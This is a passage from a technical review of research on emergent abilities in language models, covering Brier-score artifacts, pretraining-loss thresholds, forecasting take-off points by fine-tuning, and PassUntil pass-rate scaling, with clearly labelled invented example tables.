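The sum in brackets measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are. It is 1 when one option gets all the probability and 1/k when all k options get the same. On a balanced test, a model that ignores the questions gives the right option an average probability of 1/k, whichever options it favors, so its Brier score can improve only if its probabilities become less concentrated. The table shows how this could hide a sudden change, using five invented models on a four-option test.

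| Model | Average probability of right option | Average concentration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Brier score falls in a straight line. The first three steps come entirely from spreading the probability more evenly across the options. Only the last step comes from knowledge, and the probability of the right option doubles in that single step.

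Du and colleagues applied this reasoning to the LaMDA plots. The smallest model scored 0.25 on a task about Swahili and English proverbs, which seemed to them too low for a sum over all the options, so they guessed that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the sum by the number of options. Du and colleagues count two, two, four and five options in the figure's four tasks, so uniform guessing would then score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. They write that only the largest LaMDA model beats these baselines.

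The comparison depends only partly on this guess. For a two-option task, Schaeffer and colleagues define the score as the squared error on one outcome's probability, so guessing scores 0.25 with no further assumption. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses another common convention, scoring only a model's confidence in the answer it chose, and a uniform guesser on a four-option task still gets 0.1875. But the comparison for the four- and five-option tasks still rests on an unconfirmed reading of the figure.

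Schaeffer and colleagues could answer this well. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score only by reporting the probabilities it actually holds. A model that knows nothing therefore improves when it stops being certain of option A, because its probabilities now reflect its ignorance. A model can also beat the guessing baseline without a jump in its score. If four models scored 0.32, 0.29, 0.26 and 0.23 on a two-option task, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.25, only the last would beat guessing, although every step is the same size. Counting which models beat 0.25 imposes a threshold on a continuous metric.

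So Du and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that the smaller LaMDA models had no useful knowledge on these tasks. Neither the reanalysis nor the smooth Brier curve shows whether the knowledge appeared suddenly or gradually. To settle this, someone would have to plot the probability of the right option separately from the concentration.

Du and colleagues also go too far when they say that no improvement above the 0.75 baseline is real. A model that answers half of a four-option test correctly, and is completely certain of every answer, gets a Brier score of 1.0, which is worse than uniform guessing even though its accuracy is twice chance. The smaller LaMDA models probably don't fit this pattern, because their accuracy is near random, but on other tasks a poor Brier score may reflect overconfidence rather than ignorance.

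Changing the question's format could also shift a Brier curve with no change in what the model knows. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that models' probabilities match their success rates less well when they must write out the whole answer, as in BIG-Bench's default format, than when they only have to give a letter. Forecasters sometimes report a Brier skill score instead, which *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes as the improvement over always predicting the base rate. This puts guessing at zero, but it doesn't separate knowledge from concentration.

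### Scores that guessing cannot improve

On a balanced test, any model that ignores the questions gives the right option an average normalised probability of 1/k, however confident it is. Its average margin is zero if the right option is compared with the mean log-probability of the wrong options, but not if it is compared with the most probable wrong option. In that second case, a model that always gives A 0.97 and the other three letters 0.01 each has an average margin of −2.3, and it can raise this to zero just by spreading its probability evenly.

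Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer, accuracy and the Brier score on two large sets of exam questions, MMLU (57 subjects in English) and C-Eval (a Chinese equivalent). Both have four options per question, and the right answers are spread evenly over the letters. They tested checkpoints of three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Accuracy and the probability of the correct answer stayed at the level of guessing until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and then both rose. The Brier score had been improving before that, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability.

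This is better evidence than the LaMDA plots that a multiple-choice ability can stay flat on a continuous metric and then rise sharply. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, and more cautious guessing cannot raise the average probability of the correct answer. The steepness of the rise after the threshold is harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives its top option a probability of 0.28 and each of the other three 0.24, and its top option is right 40 percent of the time. Its average probability on the correct answer is 0.256. If it instead put all its probability on the same top options, that average would rise to 0.40 with no more correct answers than before.

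A flat average can also hide changes on individual questions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) groups questions from six datasets with emergent abilities by difficulty and scores performance with a variant of the Brier score. Performance on the hardest questions got worse with scale before it got better, while performance on the easiest improved, fell back and then rose steadily. Opposite changes like these could partly cancel out in the average. But the paper defines difficulty by how well models below the emergence threshold did on each question, so some of the contrast between the groups below that threshold follows from the definition.

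### Why the wrong options make forecasting harder

A score that takes the wrong options into account is a fairer measure of ability but a less predictable one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed individual questions from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks through the steps that turn a log-probability into an accuracy score. For each question, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute across the models in each of five families, including many intermediate checkpoints.

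On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. Converting this to a probability did not change the rank correlations. Normalising over the options cut the share to 40 percent. Switching to the Brier score then had little or no further effect, while switching to accuracy reduced the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

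This happens because the right option's probability doesn't determine whether the model answers correctly. If that probability is 0.4 on a four-option question, the model is right when the three wrong options split the remaining 0.6 evenly, but wrong when one of them gets all of it. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because accuracy still depends on whether a wrong option beats the right one on each question. The Brier score has the same problem, since it also depends on how probability is divided among the wrong options. Schaeffer recommended it in 2023 as a way to make sudden improvements look gradual, but the 2024 paper concludes that it doesn't restore the lost predictability.

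These correlations are limited evidence about emergence. A rank correlation measures whether a score keeps moving in one direction, so it can be perfect even for a curve with a jump. The 90 percent figure may also partly reflect general fluency, which can raise log-probabilities with no gain in ability, as in the first three models in the table at the start of this section. Some of the lower correlations may come from models that had not yet acquired the ability. Du and colleagues note that the largest model in Pythia, one of the five model families in the 2024 paper, does not beat chance on MMLU.

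Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately for each question. They found some support for this, since the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They did not test whether such forecasts would hold for larger models.

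## Does task performance take off at a particular pretraining loss?

The flat-then-rising curves on MMLU and C-Eval come from a larger study by Du and colleagues, who measured scale by pretraining loss instead of model size or compute, neither of which determines how well a model has learned. For example, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less compute, because it was trained on more and cleaner text. If abilities depend on how well a model predicts text, models of different sizes should perform alike when their losses are equal. An ability that seems to require a large model would then require only a low enough loss.

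### Three model sizes, one curve

Du and colleagues trained their 1.5- and 6-billion-parameter models on 3 trillion tokens each and their 32-billion-parameter model on 2.5 trillion. All three used the same tokenizer and the same 4:1 mixture of English and Chinese. The smallest model was trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter and the largest on 78. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, or roughly 60 to 70 per model, and tested the checkpoints on 12 datasets.

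| Type of task | English | Chinese | As pretraining loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions from memory | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Improves from the start |
| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Improves from the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | Improves from the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Improves from the start |
| School and professional exams | MMLU | C-Eval | At chance until about 2.2 |
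| Maths word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | At chance until about 2.2 |

The three models' scores fall on the same curve on every dataset when plotted against pretraining loss, but separate on most tasks when plotted against compute. This design avoids the problem with the LaMDA series, where Google began increasing the training data at the same model size where the cross-entropy curve bent. Here, models with the same loss score about the same, whether they reached it through more parameters or more data.

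A checkpoint taken partway through training lacks the benefit of the smaller and smaller adjustments normally made towards the end. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 more models to completion, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. These mostly fall on the same curves. But all 28 stay close to chance on the exams and the maths problems, so they provide no evidence of what happens once a model passes the threshold, and the case for a take-off at a loss of 2.2 rests on three training runs.

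In LLaMA and Pythia, performance also follows pretraining loss almost regardless of model size, but this has been shown only on tasks without a late take-off. These models add no evidence about a take-off on MMLU or GSM8K, because Pythia's largest model is still at chance on both tests and Meta released neither intermediate LLaMA checkpoints nor curves for them.

### From a loss threshold to a size threshold

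Du and colleagues propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. They rescale performance so that guessing scores 0, and write:

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, and f is a function that rises as L falls. To connect this with the older definition in terms of model size, they use a scaling law for models trained on a fixed number of tokens:

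L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

L∞ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, and N₀ is the size at which the loss is exactly 1 above it. The ability appears when L(N) falls below η, which means:

(N₀/N)^α < η − L∞

N > N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

With invented values of L∞ = 1.7, α = 0.3 and a threshold η of 2.2, η − L∞ is 0.5. Raising that to the power −3.33 gives about 10, so the ability appears in models larger than about 10 times N₀. A threshold of 2.1 would raise this to 21 times N₀, and one of 2.3 would lower it to 5.5 times. An error of 0.1 in the threshold, which is easy to make when reading a plot, therefore changes the required size by a factor of about two. More training data lowers L∞, and if L∞ fell to 1.6 with the threshold at 2.2, models would need to be only 5.5 times N₀. This is how the definition accounts for small, heavily trained models that have abilities once seen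 only in large ones.

Under the formula, performance jumps when the loss falls below 2.2 if f is already well above 0 at that point, but only bends upward if f starts at 0. Du and colleagues report that scores climb gradually below 2.2, so their data show a bend. If f is a straight line, a model twice the threshold size in the invented example has 19 percent of the improvement that an infinitely large model would show, one 10 times the threshold size has 50 percent, and one 100 times has 75 percent. Comparing only two models that differ in size by a factor of 10 could easily make this bend look like a jump.

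As worded, the definition covers almost every ability. An untrained network performs at chance on all 12 datasets, so each of these abilities is absent at some high loss. Even on TriviaQA, performance must have risen above chance at some point, perhaps before the first checkpoint at around 43 billion tokens. Whether a task "improves from the start" therefore depends partly on where the measurements start. Du and colleagues' more substantial claim is that performance on some tasks stays flat over a long stretch of training, with no sign of the rise that follows.

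### How flat is the flat stretch?

The flat stretch on MMLU is real. The benchmark has 14,042 questions, so the standard error of a 25 percent score is about 0.4 percentage points, and the average probability of the correct answer was also flat. C-Eval has 1,346 questions and a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a slow early rise would be harder to see there.

The maths results are weaker evidence, because Du and colleagues applied continuous metrics only to the two exam datasets. They scored GSM8K and its Chinese translation by exact match on the final answer, which the model reaches through several steps of written reasoning. When the chain of steps is long, this score can stay near zero even as each step becomes more reliable, which is the effect described in the metric-artifact argument.

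The paper's statistics suggest that this happened. For each dataset, it gives the rank correlation between loss and score. If a share q of the checkpoints score at chance, in random order, and the rest are in perfect order, the correlation has a magnitude of about 1 − q³.

| Dataset | Rank correlation | Implied share of checkpoints in random order |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.80 | 58% |
| C-Eval | 0.83 | 55% |
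| GSM8K-Chinese | 0.95 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 0.975 | 29% |

All four rows use the same checkpoints and supposedly the same threshold, so the shares should be similar. The calculation is rough because it ignores noise after the take-off, but the simplest explanation is that maths scores were already rising slowly before the loss reached 2.2, at levels too low to notice on the plot. The linear correlation for GSM8K is only 0.87. A smooth, steepening curve would produce a high rank correlation and a lower linear one.

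In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence in a second model family, OpenLLaMA, an openly available series modelled on LLaMA. They estimated that three checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model had passed the take-off point on GSM8K and none had passed it on MMLU, so maths took off at a somewhat higher loss than MMLU. All three checkpoints scored below 3 percent on GSM8K. Always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6 percent, so the first small rise need not mean that a model has solved any problems.

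The four datasets that share a threshold cover only two kinds of test, because one of the maths sets is a translation of the other and C-Eval is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU. The agreement is therefore less surprising than Du and colleagues find it. They also report clear tipping points on three BIG-Bench tasks, but without continuous metrics. Snell and colleagues add a more useful case, CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life. In their models, the probability of the correct answer still takes off on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU.

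### Learning to answer with a letter

Models normally answer MMLU and C-Eval questions with the letter of an option. To answer correctly, a model has to work out which option is right and then connect that option with its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) calls the second skill symbol binding. Asked what color corn is, a model may strongly favor "yellow" but fail to connect it with A, the letter it is listed under. Its probability for A would then stay at chance even if it knew the answer. A continuous metric would not reveal this knowledge, because it would measure the probability of the letter.

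Perhaps models acquire the knowledge gradually, then learn to answer multiple-choice questions by letter when their loss falls to about 2.2. This would explain why the 57 subjects in MMLU, from law to computer science, begin to improve together, since they all depend on that skill.

Researchers can test this by leaving out the letters. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, describes a format in which the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to the full text of each option. The paper also tracks MMLU scores through the training of OLMo-7B-0424, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Full-text scoring gave a useful signal early in training, while scores in the letter format were still at chance. In that model at least, some of the knowledge tested by MMLU was present before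 the usual score rose.

The format also affects how quickly scores seem to grow among stronger models. Gu and colleagues collected published results on ARC Challenge, the set of science questions, including these three models tested with 25 worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Full-text format | Letter format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 59.4% | 67.6% |
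| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 60.2% | 78.6% |

The best model is 7 points ahead of the worst in full-text format and 25 points ahead in letter format. Full-text scoring underrates strong models because they cannot compare the options, and it cannot handle an option such as "none of the above". It also needs a correction for the length of each option, and Gu and colleagues found that the best correction varied between datasets. Letter scoring, however, can fail to detect abilities that weak models have.

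A translation experiment shows how a labelling convention can lower a model's score. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, gave checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 two examples of Spanish sentences with English translations, followed by a new Spanish sentence. With the uninformative labels "X" and "Y" for the two languages, the model was poor at producing the first token of the translation until about 50,000 training steps, and then improved abruptly. Its accuracy on the second token, given the first, was higher and rose more gradually. When the labels were "Spanish" and "English" instead, the accuracy gap between the two tokens disappeared. The earlier checkpoints could translate, but two examples labelled "X" and "Y" were not enough to prompt them to do so.

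The ability to work out from context what a label means did appear abruptly in that experiment. If the same is true of MMLU, the take-off is real, but it reflects a general skill at following the test's format, and we can infer little from it about when models learned law or history.

Two results are hard to explain by an inability to use answer letters alone. GSM8K has no answer options, yet performance on it rises at a similar loss. The metric-artifact argument may account for that, but then two separate causes would have to act at nearly the same loss. RACE is harder to explain, because its prompts resemble MMLU's, with multiple-choice questions and worked examples, yet scores on it improve from the start. If the models had to answer RACE with letters too, an inability to use letters cannot be what held them back on MMLU. Du and colleagues do not specify how they read off the answers,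 so we don't know whether RACE required letters.

They suggest instead that MMLU takes off late because it is harder. RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge at high-school level and above. Difficulty doesn't explain everything either, since CommonsenseQA questions are about ordinary life and performance on them still takes off late in OpenLLaMA. A direct test would score the same closely spaced checkpoints in both formats, through the point where the letter score rises above chance. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares the two formats across 22 language models. This is a broader test, but it doesn't follow a single model through its take-off.

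### Fine-tuning moves the take-off point

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task. Snell and colleagues used it to ask whether models that are still at chance contain any sign of the coming rise. They worked with OpenLLaMA checkpoints at 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and four datasets: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. They described each curve with a simple formula:

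performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the floor, E is the loss at which performance starts to rise above it, and A is the slope below that loss. After fine-tuning, the curves had the same shape, but E was higher, so weaker models beat the floor. The shift was the same for all three model sizes at equal pretraining loss, and it grew with the number of fine-tuning examples.

MMLU has no formal training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on its test questions and evaluated them on a separate validation set. Thousands of worked questions should be enough to teach a model how to answer. If the letter format were the only obstacle, fine-tuned models should improve gradually from the earliest checkpoints. Their performance still stays flat and then rises, though the rise comes earlier than it does without fine-tuning. The weakest models may have been unable to learn to match options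 to letters even with that much practice. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that was already there.

In either case, the loss threshold for an ability depends on how much help the model gets. Du and colleagues' finding that a model with a pretraining loss above 2.2 performs at chance means that a short prompt does not draw the ability out.

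Snell and colleagues turned the shift into a forecasting method. They fine-tuned checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model on random subsets of the training data, some with only a few hundred examples, and fitted a curve for how the take-off point depends on the number of examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, treating the prompt as a tiny amount of fine-tuning. This gives the loss at which performance should take off without any fine-tuning. They found the actual take-off point using the larger models, which they had left out of the fit.

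On all four datasets, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. The researchers also left out the best 3-billion-parameter checkpoints to measure how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, a forecast succeeded when the first model past the take-off would need 4.3 times more training compute than any model used in the fit. The multiple was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

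These leads are short, and a margin of 0.1 is large by comparison. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a difficult programming test on which all the Llama 2 models score close to zero, they predicted a take-off at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, more than four times as large, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has trained such a model on the same data, so the forecast is untested.

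The researchers also compared several forms of the curve on the same four datasets they used to judge its accuracy, which may make the method look better than it is. However, in a fresh test on OpenLLaMA's second version, which was trained on different data, the MMLU forecast was again well within 0.1.

Snell and colleagues' formula is less informative about sharpness than it looks, because it puts a corner in every curve, whether or not the data have one. They chose it because it gives a definite take-off point, and they acknowledge that a smooth exponential described the relation between loss and performance well in earlier work. A take-off located to within 0.1 could be a sharp corner or a gentle bend.

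### A threshold shared by models trained on one task

Daniels and colleagues tested the idea of a loss threshold in a much simpler setting, where they could use a continuous metric throughout. They generated sequences of five-number vectors. Within a sequence, one fixed random rotation or reflection turns each vector into the next, so a model that has seen enough vectors can in principle predict the rest exactly. Each training example mixes segments from several sequences. A label comes before each segment, and a sequence keeps the same label when it resumes.

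The first vector after a returning label is hard to predict because the model has to look up which sequence the label belongs to. The second is easier because the model can recognise the sequence from the first vector and ignore the label. The researchers trained transformers with about 0.2, 0.7, 2.4 and 10.7 million parameters and scored them by squared error.

Errors on the first vector stayed high until late in training and then fell abruptly, while errors on the second began to fall much earlier. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the abrupt fall, because squared error gives partial credit for a near miss. Squared error also doesn't make everything look abrupt, since the same models' errors fell gradually on a single uninterrupted sequence.

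The larger models reached the abrupt change after fewer training examples. But when Daniels and colleagues plotted the errors against loss on held-out data, the first-vector error dropped at a loss of about 0.065 in all four model sizes, and the second-vector error began to drop at slightly over 0.1. (These losses are squared errors, so they can't be compared with 2.2.) In a second set of results, the smallest model changed at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others, a sizeable difference on this scale.

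This is cleaner evidence than the exam results that a shared threshold can remain under continuous scoring. It also shows that two related abilities can have different thresholds in the same models. But the loss on the horizontal axis includes the tested predictions, so task performance and loss are not independent. The results also come from models trained only on rotating vectors, and may not generalize well to models trained on the web.

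### When equal loss gives unequal performance

A pretraining loss of 2.2 is meaningful only within Du and colleagues' set-up. Loss is an average per token, and tokenizers divide text differently. If another tokenizer split the same text into 10 percent more tokens, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss of 2.0. Loss also depends on the text used, because some text is easier to predict. Du and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest comparing models on a public body of text, with a correction for vocabulary size.

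Measuring loss on the same text for every model doesn't fully solve the problem. OpenLLaMA's two versions differ only in their training data, and Snell and colleagues compared their loss on a held-out part of C4, a public collection of web text. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the second version's performance took off at a higher C4 loss than the first's. At losses between those two points, the second version performs above chance and the first does not, even when their C4 loss is the same.

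Two models can have the same average loss but very different losses on particular kinds of text. Suppose that a test collection is 90 percent general web text and 10 percent science. One model has a loss of 2.1 on the web text and 2.6 on the science, and another has 2.2 and 1.7. Both average 2.15, but the second predicts science text far better and would probably do better on a science exam. Within one model series, the training mixture stays the same, so losses on different kinds of text tend to fall together and the average is a good guide to all of them, but it may not be when comparing models from different series.

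The one exception within a series is LLaMA's 65-billion-parameter model, which performed worse in the first 10 percent of its training than smaller LLaMA models with the same loss. Du and colleagues had to read the values off published plots, and they suspect that Meta had smoothed the curves, which would distort the earliest points most.

They also cite earlier studies in which equal loss did not mean equal performance. Tay and colleagues found that ordinary transformers and Switch Transformers, which send each token through only part of the network, performed differently after fine-tuning. Shin and colleagues found that when the pretraining text changes, a model with lower perplexity is not always better at learning from examples in its prompt. Du and colleagues answer that most such studies concern fine-tuning, whereas theirs concerns prompting. That answer doesn't cover Shin and colleagues'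 result, or the difference Snell and colleagues found between OpenLLaMA's two versions using ordinary prompts.

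## What do very fine measurements of pass rates show?

A score of zero on GSM8K may mean that a model never solves a problem, or that it solves one in 50,000. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PassUntil, a method for telling these apart. It repeatedly samples answers to the same question and grades each one until r answers have passed, then divides r by the number of attempts, K. This ratio estimates the pass rate, the probability that one sampled answer is correct.

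They set r to only 1 or 2, so an easy question takes a few attempts and most of the computing goes to the hard ones. They give up after 100,000 attempts on most tasks and after 10,000 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems on which the model's code must pass every unit test.

Each answer is still graded all or nothing, as in exact match. But the pass rate behind the grades changes continuously with the model's probabilities, and PassUntil can detect pass rates as low as about one in 100,000. Hu and colleagues prefer this to a smoother metric, which they argue can't explain why exact match itself rises. In a pilot, they gave four small open models two BIG-Bench tasks, Emoji Movie (naming a film from a row of emojis) and Date Understanding. With up to 10,000 attempts per question, the models got most questions right at least once. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where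 guessing alone can give a pass rate of 25 percent and hide small improvements.

### What steady improvement looks like

To recognise an acceleration, we need to know how a pass rate behaves without one. Hu and colleagues derive this much as in the toy model of exact match, but they let some tokens of the answer be harder than others. If the loss on token i is c_i·N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters, and c is the sum of the c_i, the pass rate P is:

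P = exp(−c·N^(−α))

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

−ln P = c·N^(−α)

F = ln(−ln P) = ln c − α·ln N

Hu and colleagues call this the task scaling law. It assumes that one wording accounts for nearly all the correct answers, and that the loss on each of its tokens falls with the same exponent α and would reach zero in an infinitely large model.

In the invented series below, −ln P halves from each model to the next. If α is 0.5, each halving takes four times as many parameters.

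| Model | −ln P | Pass rate | F | Expected score on 100 questions, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 0.00001 | 2.44 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 0.003 | 1.75 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.056 | 1.06 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 24 |

F falls by 0.69 at every step, so the improvement is not accelerating, even though the first two models look incapable on an ordinary plot and the ability seems to arrive with the third and fourth. If the improvement were accelerating, F would fall by more at each step than at the one before, and its curve would be concave.

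Measurement error also has little effect on F at low pass rates. If model 1 actually passed twice as often, its F would change by only 0.06. This helps PassUntil, whose estimates are rough. With r = 1, a lucky success on an early attempt gives a very high estimate, and the average of many such estimates is about 11 times too high when the true pass rate is 0.00001. In the series above, that bias would make F fall by about 0.82 instead of 0.69 at each of the first two steps, so the line would have the wrong slope but stay nearly straight.

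### Forecasts for the 2.4-billion-parameter model

Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, one on code and the other on a mix of code and general text. The models ranged from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and each got 20 training tokens per parameter, which avoids the change in data that complicates the LaMDA results. The researchers fitted the task scaling law to the six smaller models and used it to predict the pass rate of the largest.

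They made one forecast by averaging the pass rate over all questions and fitting a single line, and another by fitting a separate curve to each question and averaging the forecasts. For hard questions with too few passes, they forecast the loss on the reference answer and converted it to a pass rate, using the relation between loss and pass rate they had found on easier questions.

| Task and training data | Measured | Forecast from one line | Forecast from separate curves |
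|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% (9% too high) | 5.987% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.279% | 5.191% (21% too high) | 4.402% (3% too high) |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% (9% too high) | 0.352% (1.7% too high) |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% (9% too low) | 0.311% (19% too high) |

The abstract mentions only the 0.05 percent error, which is partly due to luck. Even with 1,600 attempts at each of the 164 problems, the measured value could have a sampling error of up to 0.8 percent, many times the gap between forecast and result. The largest model also has only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, so these are short extrapolations.

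The results still support the metric-artifact argument for Emoji Movie, a standard example of an emergent ability. Small models fail the task completely in conventional tests, but when F is measured finely enough, it falls along a nearly straight line.

Two HumanEval problems show why Hu and colleagues fitted questions separately. On the easier one, the pass rate rose from 0.4 percent in the smallest model to 80 percent in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the harder one, the three smallest models never passed, and that model passed 0.8 percent of the time. Averaging the two hides most of the improvement on the harder problem.

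Even the easier problem's pass rate rises unevenly, from 35 percent at 0.2 billion parameters to 36 percent at 0.5 billion and 57 percent at 0.9 billion. All the published values for these two problems are multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests 1,600 attempts per model and a sampling error of only about 1 percentage point. The plateau therefore probably reflects differences between the trained models. When a series has only one model of each size, a chance difference between training runs can look like a feature of the scaling curve.

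### Five tasks on which improvement speeds up

The main finding about emergence concerns eight BIG-Bench tasks known as unnatural in-context learning. Each prompt contains four worked examples of an odd rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new case. In the Dates task, it must rewrite 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. In other tasks, it must copy a list, spell a word backwards, or do sums in which 10 − 10 equals 20.

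Hu and colleagues found that F is concave on five of the eight tasks, a pattern they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts, which leaves too few points to judge the shape of F.

If the finding holds, it is a different kind of evidence from the usual sudden rise in accuracy. Exact match turns a steady fall in loss into a straight line on this plot, so exact match alone cannot explain a concave curve. A lack of test data cannot explain it either, because PassUntil measured pass rates that ordinary tests would record as zero. The finding would also make forecasts unreliable, because a straight line fitted to the small models' results would underestimate the large models' performance.

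### Why reasoning steps slow the curve and rival circuits speed it up

Hu and colleagues prove that if a task requires several reasoning steps to all succeed, and each step follows the task scaling law, performance has the opposite shape to sudden emergence. This need for every step to succeed is commonly suggested as the reason abilities emerge suddenly.

Suppose a question takes two steps, with exponents α₁ and α₂. Both must succeed, so their pass rates multiply and their negative logarithms add:

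−ln P = c₁·N^(−α₁) + c₂·N^(−α₂)

The steepness of F is an average of α₁ and α₂, with each exponent weighted by its term's share of the sum. As N grows, the term with the larger exponent shrinks faster and loses weight, so the average moves towards the smaller exponent and F flattens. The slowest-improving step increasingly limits the whole chain. The same reasoning applies to any number of steps, and F stays straight only if they all have the same exponent. The theorem therefore rules out the length of the chain as a cause of acceleration, but it doesn't cover chains in which a step itself accelerates.

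Hu and colleagues propose another cause. A circuit is a part of the network that performs a particular computation, and a model may contain several that can solve the same task. Suppose there are two, each following the task scaling law, and the task's pass rate equals that of the better one. (Hu and colleagues call this majority voting, but their formula takes the maximum.) Each circuit's F is a straight line, and a higher pass rate means a lower F, so the task's F is whichever line is lower. If the lines cross, the task's F follows the shallower line before the crossing and the steeper one after it, which makes the curve concave.

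The table combines the same two components in three ways. Component A has −ln P = 8N^(−0.1), and component B has −ln P = 20N^(−0.5), with N in arbitrary units. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is not from Hu and colleagues.

| How A and B combine | F at N = 1 | F at N = 10 | F at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps that must both succeed | 3.33 | 2.54 | 1.95 |
| Two circuits, of which the better one counts | 2.08 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
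| Two questions, with their pass rates averaged | 2.16 | 1.85 | 0.97 |

F falls by 0.8 and then 0.6 with two steps, and by 0.2 and then 1.2 with two circuits. A straight line through the first two circuit values would forecast a pass rate of 0.7 percent at N = 100, but the true rate is 13.5 percent.

### Averaging over questions can do the same

The last row of the table is a problem for Hu and colleagues' interpretation. F falls by about 0.3 and then by 0.9, although improvement doesn't accelerate on either question and the model needs no second circuit. At N = 1, question A's pass rate is about 160,000 times question B's, so the average almost entirely reflects A. At N = 100, the model passes B 13.5 percent of the time and A only 0.6 percent, so the average mostly reflects B, which improves faster.

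The arithmetic is nearly the same as for circuits. When two pass rates differ greatly, their average is about half the larger one, and halving a small pass rate barely changes F. We therefore can't tell from a concave curve for the average whether the fast and slow components are circuits in the model or questions in the test.

The questions have to differ in how fast performance on them improves, and a difference in difficulty is not enough. If A and B both had an exponent of 0.5, F would fall by 1.00 and then by 0.96, so the decline would slow slightly. At larger sizes, averaging can also slow the curve, as pass rates on the easier questions approach 100 percent.

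Hu and colleagues fitted only averages on the unnatural tasks, reasoning that the questions in each task were made to test one skill and "might be devoid of difficulty variation". But in their own HumanEval results, pass rates on different questions improve at quite different speeds. The assumption may well hold for Dates, because date conversions vary less than programming problems. They could have checked it by plotting F separately for each of the 20 questions.

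Another check would be to take the logarithm of each question's pass rate before averaging. If every question follows the task scaling law, the average of −ln P is a sum of power laws, as it is for a chain of reasoning steps, and its F can only be straight or flatten. A concave curve would mean that at least one question accelerates. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI averaged logarithms in this way when it forecast GPT-4's HumanEval results. The check requires at least one pass on every question, since the logarithm of zero is undefined, but PassUntil's main strength is finding rare passes.

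### How firm is the finding?

Hu and colleagues used 20 questions per task and estimated standard errors by repeatedly resampling those questions. This shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions, but not how much it would change if they trained the models again. The uneven HumanEval curve suggests that the variation from retraining is sizeable.

Dates improves smoothly from the smallest model upwards, but Hu and colleagues describe the other tasks as "a bit twisty". A strictly concave curve can't twist, so for some of the five tasks counted as concave, the label must describe the overall trend and not every point. They also report an inverse trend on the two-digit sums, which normally means that larger models do worse. A curve that worsens before it improves is also concave, but few people would call it accelerated emergence. It is unclear whether the two-digit sums are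 among the five.

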